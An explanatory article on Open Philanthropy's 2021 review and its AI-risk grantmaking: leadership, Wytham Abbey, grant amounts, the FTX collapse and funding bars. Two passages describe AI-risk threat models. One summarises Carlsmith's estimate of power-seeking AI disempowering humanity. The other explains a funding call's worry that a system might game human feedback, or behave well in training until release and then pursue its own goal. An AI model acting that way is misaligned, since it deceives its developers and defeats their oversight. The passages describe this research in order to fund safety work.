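# Open Philanthropy's "Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022" and its funding of work on AI risk

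## What is the 2021 review, and who was in charge when it was written?

Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that advises very wealthy donors on what to fund, published its annual review, *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, on 12 May 2022. Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who were then its co-chief executives, wrote the review. Most of it concerns malaria nets, farm animals, housing policy and other subjects outside computing. But Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in its profile *Holden Karnofsky*, counts Open Philanthropy among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015, so its yearly plans mattered to people seeking funding for that work. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

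The review is part of a yearly series that goes back to a post on progress in 2014. It compares the previous year's goals with what was achieved. Karnofsky and Berger twice quote a passage from the previous review, introducing it with the words "Last year, we wrote". The first passage lists the fields in which Open Philanthropy expected to continue making grants, with an expected total of over $200 million, and they report that the actual total was over $400 million. The second lists the research team's tasks, including a fuller assessment of the risks from "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and they follow it with a list of publications. Three sections end with plans for 2022. Berger quoted those plans a year later in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, including some that the organisation had missed.

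This is a fair check on whether an organisation did what it had announced, but a much weaker one on whether the grants did any good. Open Philanthropy could meet the goal of continuing to fund a field just by funding it, and it chose both the goals and the highlights.

### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to help donors with little time for research find charities backed by strong evidence. In 2011, Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, set up the foundation Good Ventures to give away most of their fortune. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna describe an early conversation with Karnofsky as a turning point. He told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability and that iodised salt easily prevents it, and they began to wonder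 how many similar problems there were.

The two organisations started a joint project inside GiveWell in 2011, called GiveWell Labs, to look for giving opportunities in any field. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and a separate company on 1 June 2017, and it shortened its name in 2019. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) explained the split by the difference in standards. GiveWell looked for proven charities that could absorb more money, while the newer project looked for problems that were important, neglected and open to progress, and accepted debatable judgement calls. The association with GiveWell had confused some people about what Open Philanthropy was looking for, and Karnofsky did not want its more debatable work to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. Grants to reduce the risks of a technology that did not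 yet exist were plainly among that more debatable work.

Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company because a private foundation would have had less freedom to spend staff time on investments or on groups without full charitable status. Its staff investigate grants, but other bodies pay the money out. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, the most common of these was Good Ventures, which had no employees of its own and relied on Open Philanthropy's research. Karnofsky and Berger therefore write that they "recommended" over $400 million in 2021.

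In Open Philanthropy's earliest days, staff got a grant approved by emailing Tuna. Later they made many decisions by themselves, and then the donors became more involved again. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that some decisions the staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the views of Tuna and Moskovitz, and that Open Philanthropy had never ultimately controlled their money. The year 2021 probably fell in the period when the staff had the most latitude, but even then they had it because the two donors allowed it.

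That dependence also explains the change of name. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that for most of its history it had worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". By 2025 it was also raising money from other donors, who had given over $100 million through it in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Still, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that, as of September 2026, most of the $7 billion given away had come from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune.

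### Two chief executives, two portfolios

Karnofsky had led Open Philanthropy since it left GiveWell. In June 2021 he announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger would join him as an equal. Berger had worked with him since 2011 and helped found GiveWell Labs. Karnofsky explained that the promotion formalized an existing division of the job. Berger led most of the work that aimed at verifiable results within the lifetimes of people alive today, while Karnofsky spent more and more of his time on the very long-run future.

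Berger's half, named Global Health and Wellbeing, covered global health and development (including the grants to charities that GiveWell recommends), scientific research, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, and the search for new causes of the same type. Karnofsky's half, Longtermism, covered AI risk, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and efforts to get more people working to protect the long-run future. He also oversaw the research on these subjects, so both the AI grants and the AI reports in the 2021 review came from his half.

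Until then Open Philanthropy had called Berger's side "near-termist". Karnofsky dropped the word because it gave the false impression that this work placed no value on future generations. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also renamed the Longtermism portfolio, calling it Global Catastrophic Risks. Berger explained that AI and engineered pandemics were not only long-term issues.

The larger difference was in how the two teams judged grants. Berger's team gave more weight to evidence, precedent and track record, and measured a grant roughly by how much health (in years of life, for example) or wellbeing it added worldwide. Karnofsky's team asked roughly how much a grant raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future. No one can observe that quantity, as Karnofsky acknowledged. He said his staff could track intermediate effects, but some of the key premises would probably not become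 clear for decades or more. He expected Berger's grants to show recognisable results within about ten years, which also made it easier to learn from them and change course. The difference was not absolute, since Berger's team also funded policy advocacy and science with a low chance of a large payoff. Still, the people who made the AI grants in the review did not claim to have the kind of evidence that supports malaria nets.

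Berger and Karnofsky, the two chief executives, both reported directly to the board, so neither was the other's superior. When Open Philanthropy became independent in 2017, its board members were Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld, Berger and Karnofsky. If the board was the same in 2021, the chief executives reported to a board that consisted of themselves, their main donors and the head of GiveWell.

### How the arrangement ended

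It lasted less than two years in practice, because on 8 March 2023 Karnofsky began a leave of absence to work on AI safety himself. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), he wrote that transformative AI might arrive soon, possibly within the decade. He did not put the chance above 50 per cent, but it was too high for his comfort. He thought he might do more good by working on the problem directly than by choosing grants. He meant to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would commit not to build or release systems that a systematic evaluation had found too dangerous. He also said he had always hoped to build several organisations rather than run one indefinitely.

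In the same post, Karnofsky gave a second explanation for the events of 2021. He, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without him, and Berger's promotion had been "a major step in this direction" because it put Berger in charge of more than half of the staff and the giving. Karnofsky had not mentioned this plan when he announced the promotion. The two explanations are compatible, but the second changes how the 2022 review reads. Early in 2023, he wrote that the four had been discussing and preparing for his leave for over a year. By that account, the preparations began before May 2022, when he and Berger publicly described their new structure without suggesting that it might be temporary.

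A reader commenting on Karnofsky's post asked whether AI would lose money under a chief executive from the global health side. Moskovitz answered that the division of funds between the portfolios was one of the few decisions that the four of them had always made together, and that he expected spending on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future) to rise. So although the co-chief executives had divided the grantmaking, a group that included the donors still made the most consequential choice, how much each side could spend. Berger reported that through 2022 about 70 per cent of all funding had gone to his side and 30 per cent to Karnofsky's. He attributed the smaller share mostly to a shortage of good longtermist opportunities.

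Berger had already stood in as sole chief executive during Karnofsky's parental leave in 2021, and he did so again from March 2023. He took the post permanently in July, which Karnofsky (2023) announced on the 27th in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*. Karnofsky became Director of AI Strategy, and Emily Oehlsen, who had joined only in April 2021, took over Global Health and Wellbeing. Early in 2024 Berger brought back Howie Lempel, who had led Open Philanthropy's first work on catastrophic risks ten years before, as interim managing director for that area, the counterpart to Oehlsen's role.

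In April 2024 Karnofsky left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he wanted it to be clearer who controlled the money. He no longer took much part in grantmaking, but people could easily think he did, and his marriage to the president of a major AI company added to the confusion. He initially kept his seat on the board, but by 2025 Open Philanthropy no longer listed him as a member. He has since joined the technical staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where he works on its policy for managing the risks of more capable systems.

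When Karnofsky left, Open Philanthropy lost the person most responsible for its turn towards AI. In the organisation's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger credited Karnofsky with changing his own mind and then leading the organisation to put much more weight on global catastrophes. According to Smith, Berger was a bit sceptical of the AI work when he arrived. By 2026, when he was still chief executive, he thought the early bets on it looked "quite prescient".

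### The test of Wytham Abbey

The funding of Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford, shows how the division of labour could go wrong. Open Philanthropy agreed in November 2021 to fund the purchase, and the Effective Ventures Foundation bought the house in April 2022 as a venue for workshops and conferences. The foundation was a British charity that hosted projects of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Good Ventures' grant record lists two grants totalling £17,324,697 (about $23.2 million) for purchase, renovation and running costs. Karnofsky and Berger do not mention the house among the community-building grants in their review.

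The grant was meant to support the growing community of people who worked on catastrophic risks, so it fell on Karnofsky's side of the organisation. Berger discussed it again in March 2024 and separated two complaints that critics often treated as one. One was that the house was poor value. When the proposal arrived, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was promising huge sums to the same community. Money seemed abundant, so Open Philanthropy had lowered its bar, the minimum value for money that it asks of a grant. After FTX collapsed, the bar rose and the house no longer met it. Berger did not count this as much of an error. He argued that if a funder's past grants all still look good after expected funding has halved, the funder was spending too timidly before.

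Berger accepted the other complaint. People could mock the purchase as an "effective altruist castle", and it became a symbol of hypocrisy that hurt the reputations of many people and organisations who had no part in the decision. Berger thought he had made a mistake by not objecting. He had judged at the time that the purchase posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution, "so it wasn't my place to try to stop it".

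That sentence is the best evidence available of how having two chief executives worked from the inside. Berger evidently understood his role as leaving Karnofsky's grants alone unless they endangered the whole organisation. Under that rule, harm to outsiders gave him no reason to step in. The structure therefore removed one person who might have felt obliged to question the grant. But blaming the structure for the grant would go too far, because Berger also misjudged how the purchase would look, and a sole chief executive who made the same mistake might have approved it too.

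Open Philanthropy had agreed with the charity beforehand that it would ask for a sale if the venue proved poor value, and it later did. A critic who commented on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* called the sale public relations and a betrayal of effective altruism's principles, arguing that charities should spend money where it does the most good, not where it protects their image. Berger said the reason for selling was the higher bar, and he discussed reputation only in relation to whether he should have opposed the purchase. But he also concluded that Open Philanthropy should expect more from grants that might look extravagant, so the critic was right that appearances would count for more from then on.

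Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported that the house eventually sold for £5.95 million. That was about a third of the two grants combined, but the difference overstates the loss on the building, because part of it paid for renovation and for running the venue, which did host events. Even so, Berger had defended the purchase as a reasonable bet before anyone knew the sale price, and recovering only a third of the money makes that defence harder to sustain.

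## What did the review report about AI in 2021, and what did it leave out?

Karnofsky and Berger gave one overall figure for 2021, over $400 million, and no figure for AI. The goal of over $200 million was modest, since Open Philanthropy had already recommended that much in 2020, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, which set the same goal again. The whole increase could have come from Open Philanthropy's decision to raise its support for the charities that GiveWell recommends from $100 million to $300 million. Finding out how AI funding changed requires going through the individual grants.

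### Why subtraction does not work

Part of the $300 million was only a promise, so subtracting it from the $400 million does not give a reliable figure for AI and every other field combined. Berger (2021) announced the $300 million on 19 November in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* and explained that Open Philanthropy would hold some of it back until GiveWell knew which charities most needed money. He expected GiveWell to carry roughly $100 million over into 2022.

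That forecast was far off. *Update on GiveWell's strategy* (Arjmand, 2022), a paper for GiveWell's March board meeting, put the amount spent at about $280 million and the amount carried over at about $20 million, though staff were still confirming the figures. In July, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) said that Open Philanthropy had recommended $300 million of grants, as if the full amount had been spent. So it is unclear which of these amounts Karnofsky and Berger included in their total.

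The total is also a minimum. It should include the $50 million that Open Philanthropy gave to start Just Impact, an independent organisation that took over its criminal justice programme. With the $300 million for GiveWell and at least $67 million for the AI grants described below, that makes about $417 million, before counting any grants for biosecurity, farm animals, science or community building. Either the true total was well above $400 million or Karnofsky and Berger did not count some of this money.

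### The four grantees in the review

Karnofsky and Berger covered the AI grants in two sentences. They named four recipients but gave no amounts. In the same list, they gave amounts for five of the GiveWell grants. The largest of these, $27 million for bednets in Nigeria, was smaller than one of the AI grants.

It went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studies how new technologies affect national and international security. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* gives the amount as $38,920,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy had helped create CSET with a first grant in January 2019, and intended the new money particularly for work on security and AI. In the same month, CSET received $3,330,000 for biosecurity research, which Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists under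 a different programme. The two grants probably make up the $42 million grant that CSET announced. CSET said the money would fund it through 2025 and brought its total funding since 2019 to over $100 million.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments, companies and other institutions should handle AI. Good Ventures records a grant of $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training people who want to enter the field, in *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building*. The grant was likely awarded in December 2021, because Open Philanthropy refers in a later grant to its "December 2021 support" for GovAI.

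*Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that Open Philanthropy's staff did not know whether achieving many policy goals would be good or bad for society in the long run. Pushing harder for such goals has little expected value, so staff favoured funding research that might show which goals were worth pursuing. They gave the GovAI grants as an example.

Redwood Research was a new organisation working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it, totalling $9,420,000, as general support that Redwood could spend as it saw fit. Good Ventures lists only two grants, worth $8,790,000 together. Another donor may have paid the remaining $630,000, since Good Ventures does not fund everything Open Philanthropy recommends.

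The fourth recipient, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is harder to match to a grant. Karnofsky and Berger describe a major grant for research on the trends and impacts of AI and computing. A grant of $13,277,348 over four years fits that description, but Good Ventures, in *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*, dates it to March 2022. According to Open Philanthropy, an earlier grant for the same work dates from November 2020 and was for only $550,688. Karnofsky and Berger most likely counted the later grant because staff had decided on it before the formal award.

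Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT research, set out to use the first grant to measure how better algorithms affect economic growth, collect data on how much computing power machine learning methods use, and estimate what large AI projects cost. He used the second to start a larger project, FutureTech, as MIT CSAIL reported in *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*. This work is useful to a funder that wants to know how fast AI is advancing, though it doesn't directly make AI systems safer.

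Of the four, only Redwood did technical safety research. The other three worked on policy or on forecasting and economics, and CSET's grant was about four times as large as Redwood's.

### The Berkeley centre and the smaller grants

The largest AI grant of 2021 that Karnofsky and Berger did not name went to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, heads the center.

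In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, to launch the centre. Staff wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field. They thought a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps build a career in it. They also knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks that worried them. Russell estimated that the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Staff forecast a 50 per cent chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of their technical advisers.

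Good Ventures, in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, awarded in January 2021. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than double the earlier rate but only a third of the budget that Russell had hoped to reach. Open Philanthropy amended the amount in April 2024, so the original figure may have been different. Its one-sentence explanation for the renewal was that a longer commitment and more money would let CHAI expand its research and student training. It did not mention there whether the 2016 forecast had come true, which would have been a good test of the staff's judgement.

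The 2021 review does not name CHAI. Karnofsky had reported continued support for CHAI in the 2020 review without identifying the grant, and he may have meant the January 2021 renewal. If so, staff assigned the CHAI grant, like the MIT grant, to the year in which they decided on it, a few months before the award. The omission would then reflect how staff dated the grant and would not suggest that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in CHAI.

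Karnofsky and Berger also left out several smaller grants. One supported Percy Liang's research on safety and alignment at Stanford. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* reproduces Open Philanthropy's explanation that the money should speed up technical work and bring younger researchers into alignment. Another grant paid for doctoral students. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* put the cost at about $1,000,000 over five years for four students, chosen from 397 applicants. However, Open Philanthropy published profiles of five students, and Good Ventures lists the same fellowship at $1,300,000, so a fifth student probably joined after the first estimate. The 2020 class had ten students.

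In October Good Ventures also recorded a $425,800 grant to study misalignment in language models, the type of system that ChatGPT made famous a year later. The grant was about one per cent of the size of the CSET grant.

The table brings together the AI grants of 2021. Yearly averages are the amount divided by the length of the grant.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Length | Average per year |
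|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, general support | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years | $13.0 million |
| CHAI, renewal | January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.4 million |
| Redwood Research, general support | 2021 | $9,420,000 | – | – |
| GovAI, field building | December 2021 | $2,537,600 | 2 years | $1.3 million |
| Stanford University, alignment research | 2021 | $1,500,000 | 3 years | $0.5 million |
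| AI Fellowship, 2021 class | April 2021 | about $1,000,000 | 5 years | $0.2 million |
| Language Model Safety Fund | October 2021 | $425,800 | – | – |
| Wilson Center, AI policy training | April 2021 | $291,214 | – | – |
| University of Cambridge, machine learning research | April 2021 | $250,000 | – | – |
| Georgetown University, policy fellowship | 2021 | $246,564 | – | – |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, AI standards | July 2021 | $25,000 | – | – |

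These grants add up to about $66.6 million, not counting a further grant that CSET received in January 2021. Open Philanthropy also made small grants around this time to the Montreal research institute Mila ($237,931) and to SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers ($195,000).

### What a yearly total can and cannot show

CSET's August grant makes up 58 per cent of the $66.6 million. CSET is a security think tank, and if its funding is not counted as AI safety, the year's total is below $28 million.

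Timing also distorts the figure, because a five-year grant counts in full in the year of the award and not at all in later years, even though the recipient is still spending it. The five grants in the table with a known length total about $56 million, but on average they supply only about $17 million a year. CHAI would appear to receive nothing from its main grant in 2022, although the grant gave it about $2.4 million a year to spend. Awards could therefore fall after a year like 2021 while grantees' budgets stayed level or grew.

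The best-known attempt at a year-by-year count, Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (last updated in January 2025), has the same weakness, as he acknowledges. McAleese added up grants from the public databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funders. He counted work on reducing risks from advanced AI, including existential risks, and excluded subjects such as fairness, privacy and unemployment. He subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, to avoid counting them twice. His main chart leaves out most small funders, academic grants and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, so he considers it a conservative estimate.

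McAleese found that funding rose by about $13 million a year on average, while Open Philanthropy's contribution fluctuated sharply. He attributed the fluctuations to its large multi-year grants, citing the 2021 CHAI renewal as an example. For the start of the period, he cites the careers organisation 80,000 Hours' estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The FTX Future Fund had added about $32 million by August 2022, by McAleese's estimate, though some of those grants may never have reached their recipients.

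The upward trend from 2019 to 2022 is believable, but the figure for any single year depends heavily on what one counts. McAleese left out the $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, received in 2021. That was about twice the $336 million that, by his count, Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety since 2017. Leaving it out was reasonable because the institute had not yet spent most of the money, but by that standard the unspent portions of the CHAI and CSET grants should not count in 2021 either.

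McAleese also found that Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, while the average was $1.67 million. A few very large grants pull the average up, and a decision on one of them can change a whole year's total. The amounts missing from the review therefore matter, because a reader who saw only the four names could not have known that one recipient got about fifteen times as much as another.

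### The research on AI risk

Open Philanthropy also employed researchers to examine the beliefs behind its grants, in what it called worldview investigations. Earlier reports had mostly asked when transformative AI might arrive. For 2021 Karnofsky promised at least two more reports, on timelines and risks, and he wanted the work on risks to inform "today's priorities". He had also acknowledged that the questions crossed so many fields that the analysts would never be truly expert in any of them, and that suitable people were hard to hire.

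Karnofsky and Berger could list two reports and a shorter piece, so Open Philanthropy met the target, although one of the reports was still a draft. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the draft. He asked how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. He broke the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

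- People become able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation (65 per cent).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
- Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
- Some of the systems in use seek power and cause great damage (65 per cent).
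- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40 per cent).
- The outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. In May 2022, the month the review appeared, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The numbers are his personal judgements, and the result is very sensitive to them. Doubling the third probability, for instance, would double the answer. The method is still useful because a critic can see which step to dispute. It also gives a funder some idea of where money might help. Alignment research applies mainly to the third step, while governance work could weaken the incentives in the second or limit the damage later.

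In his report, Tom Davidson examined whether AI could bring about "explosive" growth before 2100, meaning that the world economy would grow by more than 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. He compared long-run growth data with economists' models. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when richer societies began to have fewer children. If AI could do nearly all human work, extra output could again pay for extra workers, this time machines, and growth could speed up. Davidson concluded that this was plausible but far from certain, and he found no good economic reason to rule it out. His report supports the premise that AI could matter enormously, but it does not show that the grants would make AI safer.

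The shorter piece was Karnofsky's list of important alignment questions that people could usefully work on. It is the most directly connected to grantmaking, because researchers can learn from it what a major funder wants to know.

Neither report led to a published budget. In global health, research and spending were much more closely connected. Two researchers built a model of how fast to spend, and Karnofsky wrote that it informed the $100 million for GiveWell's charities in 2020. In 2021 Berger's team revised its estimates again and lowered its bar for GiveWell's recommendations by about 20 per cent, which was one of his stated reasons for tripling the sum. Karnofsky and Berger do not describe using Carlsmith's 5 per cent or Davidson's growth models to set an amount for AI. The reports could justify having an AI programme, but they did not settle whether it should spend $30 million or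 $300 million a year.

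## What was planned for 2022, and what happened that year?

Karnofsky and Berger planned to recommend roughly twice as much money in 2022 as in 2021, and three times as much by 2025. The 2021 total was just over $400 million, so the targets were about $800 million and then about $1.2 billion a year. They did not say how much of either sum would go to each programme. About AI, they said only that they expected to continue making grants.

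The review also described a new way of finding grantees through open calls, which are public invitations to apply for funding. Staff had found most grantees through their own searches and contacts, and Open Philanthropy hoped the calls would uncover good projects that staff would otherwise have missed. The largest, the Regranting Challenge, offered $150 million to between one and five grantmaking programmes at other foundations. Smaller calls were open to students, people early in their careers, academics designing courses on the long-run future, and organisers of university groups. The main call for AI safety research had closed in January, and its awards date from April, the month before the review was published.

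### The call for alignment projects

In that call, Open Philanthropy asked for projects on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, in which large neural networks learn from data. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years. Applicants had to describe the steps of the project, what could be learned from it if it went well, and how that would make AI systems less likely to take power from people.

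Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal explained the reasoning behind the call. They considered what could go wrong if developers trained a powerful system by having people score its behaviour. The behaviour might be too complex for people to judge. A system that understood its judges well might learn to do things that only looked good to them. Even with accurate scores, it might pursue the wrong goal in situations that didn't arise in training. Or it might behave well throughout training so that its developers would release it, then pursue its own goal.

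Open Philanthropy wanted research in four directions: measuring and forecasting risks from AI, helping people give better feedback on difficult tasks, working out what happens inside neural networks (interpretability), and building systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe. Honest systems could also help people give better feedback by telling them what the systems' actions would lead to.

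Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gave the total as $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy raised the figure to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and Good Ventures' record under the same title, updated in May 2025, now gives $16,604,737. All three figures are for the same April 2022 award, so a total of the 2022 grants calculated today will be higher than one calculated at the time.

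The first list had 24 recipients, 20 of them affiliated with an institution, nearly always a university. Seven worked on human feedback and seven on truthfulness, but only two on measuring and forecasting risks. Several were established researchers at universities such as Columbia, Stanford and Berkeley. But applicants had an obvious reason to describe existing work in the terms the funder preferred, so the list is better evidence that the money attracted good researchers than that those researchers shared Open Philanthropy's worries.

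### The other large AI grants

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, which it had already supported in 2021, $10,700,000 over 18 months for general support. Its record of the next grant to Redwood dates this one to August 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, which does technical research and tries to bring more people into the field.

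The fellowship for doctoral students also grew, from four or five fellows in 2021 to eleven in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* estimates the cost at $1,840,000 over five years, with an award date of April 2022. The 2020 class of ten students cost about $2,300,000. The 2022 class cost less at least partly because the Future of Life Institute paid half the funding for five of the fellows.

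These four awards total about $32.2 million, and all mainly supported technical work or the people who do it, unlike most of the AI grants named in the 2021 review. The sum does not cover the whole year, because Berger also listed an AI policy grant to the Center for a New American Security, and the $13.3 million for MIT belongs to 2022 by award date.

### Why total giving did not double

Berger reported that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022. That was about 1.6 times the 2021 total and about $150 million short of doubling it. He attributed the change of plan to a fall in the stock market, which had reduced the money available.

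Open Philanthropy fell short of its doubling target by about as much as it cut from its planned 2022 giving to GiveWell's recommended charities. In November 2021 it had announced tentative plans to give those charities $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023, but it reserved the right to reconsider if its available assets changed materially. On 5 July 2022, less than eight weeks after the review appeared, Berger and Favaloro set the 2022 amount at $350 million.

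Open Philanthropy cut back while GiveWell was finding more than the roughly $430 million worth of good opportunities that Berger and Favaloro had expected for the year. GiveWell lowered its forecast of the money it would receive to between $500 million and $600 million, because it expected less from other donors as well as from Open Philanthropy.

The cut fell on GiveWell's charities because they can often repeat the same programme in more places, so an extra million dollars does nearly as much good as the million before. Many of their grants therefore have similar value for money, and a small rise in the bar can rule out a lot of them at once. Open Philanthropy contrasted this with research, giving the example of a charity that studies malaria treatments. Its first $10 million might be four times as cost-effective as the next $10 million, because there may not be enough specialists to hire.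 A moderate rise in the bar would then exclude only the later money. This change to the bar applied to Berger's global health side, and AI grants did not face a similar revision until November.

If Berger counted the whole $150 million of the Regranting Challenge in the 2022 total, that one contest accounts for more than half of the increase of about $250 million. Increased funding for GiveWell's charities accounts for another $50 million, which leaves roughly $50 million for growth everywhere else. Berger wrote that longtermist spending grew that year, but the rounded totals allow only a modest rise unless other programmes shrank.

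By the end of 2022 the available assets had lost almost half their value. Open Philanthropy had also increased its giving, so the share of its remaining assets that it gave away in a year had roughly tripled. Berger expected to recommend over $700 million in 2023 and no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025.

### The loss of the FTX Future Fund

Until November 2022 Open Philanthropy shared the field with a large new funder, the FTX Future Fund, which began in February with money from the founders of FTX. Beckstead, who had helped write the call for alignment projects, ran it. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had awarded $160 million by 1 September. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Future Fund, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, of which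 76, worth $20 million, were for AI. Some of the awarded money never reached recipients. Our World in Data, for instance, turned down an offer after checking where the money came from.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the FTX Future Fund's team resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. A few hours before their post, Karnofsky had announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI.

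Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX. But Karnofsky (2022) explained in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that when another funder is lost, projects must meet a higher standard to get a grant from the one that remains. Suppose a funder can afford to support the best 50 of 100 applicants. If another funder disappears and 30 of its grantees apply too, the remaining funder can still support only 50, now out of 130. Some projects that would have received a grant a month earlier no longer do.

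Karnofsky also argued for a higher bar because the community working on these problems was growing, as was Open Philanthropy's rate of spending. Another reason was that its capital had fallen, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had dropped. He warned that press estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth made Open Philanthropy's finances look worse than they were, because they left out money already held in foundations. Four days later Kahn put Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion.

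During the pause, Open Philanthropy would still keep its existing promises, give its core grantees money they needed to avoid serious disruption, and consider urgent requests, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to meet the new bar. People could still apply to the open calls, but staff would not evaluate most new applications until the pause ended. The November grant to the Center for AI Safety may have fallen under one of these exceptions, or staff may have decided on it before the pause.

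Readers of Karnofsky's post disagreed about how much Open Philanthropy should do for the Future Fund's stranded grantees. A commenter called Jakob wanted it to spend more for about a year. He argued that Open Philanthropy had often said it lacked good projects to fund, and that people it trusted had already vetted these projects, which were already running. He also thought a rescue would reassure future founders that taking risks would not ruin them. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had probably accepted weaker projects because money was so plentiful, and suggested three-month grants to help people move on. Jakob then proposed asking the fund's former staff which of their grants they valued most.

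Jakob's proposal answers much of Ozden's objection, since a ranking by the former staff would have separated the strongest projects from those funded because money was plentiful. Open Philanthropy did something similar when it opened a programme for affected Future Fund grantees and included some grants by FTX-related funders in working out its new funding bar.

Another commenter, Will Aldred, asked whether money should move from global health to longtermist work to replace what FTX had given. Jonathan Paulson asked whether Open Philanthropy had moved money the other way when FTX arrived. Tyler Johnston looked at the grants database and saw no sign that it had. That weakens the case for automatically moving money to longtermist work now, though it doesn't show how much each side should get. Open Philanthropy had decided that autumn to reconsider how it divided money between the two. Berger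 explained that the longtermist programmes could now use more money, while the fall in assets made the choice between the two sides more painful.

### How Karnofsky reset the bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year, after about seven weeks. Karnofsky (2023) announced this on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* and described how his staff had set the new bar for funding.

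Open Philanthropy began by ranking nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months. Each team's lead ranked its grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leads. A grant was to rank above another if Open Philanthropy would have chosen it when it could make only one of the two. The judgements rested on rough estimates of impact and on the grantmakers' intuitions. Staff sometimes split a grant into parts, because the first $1 million for a project might be worth much more than the next.

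They could use the ranking to see which past grants any given budget would have covered. They divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and compared the cost of funding everything down to tier 2, tier 3 and so on. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants would qualify only under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate and did not create an expectation of very long-term support.

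About 40 per cent of the money in Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grants over those 18 months went to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70 per cent to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky gave the midpoint, 55 per cent, as a reasonable estimate of the share that would have been funded under the new rules. He was in effect assuming that about half of the tier 5 money would qualify.

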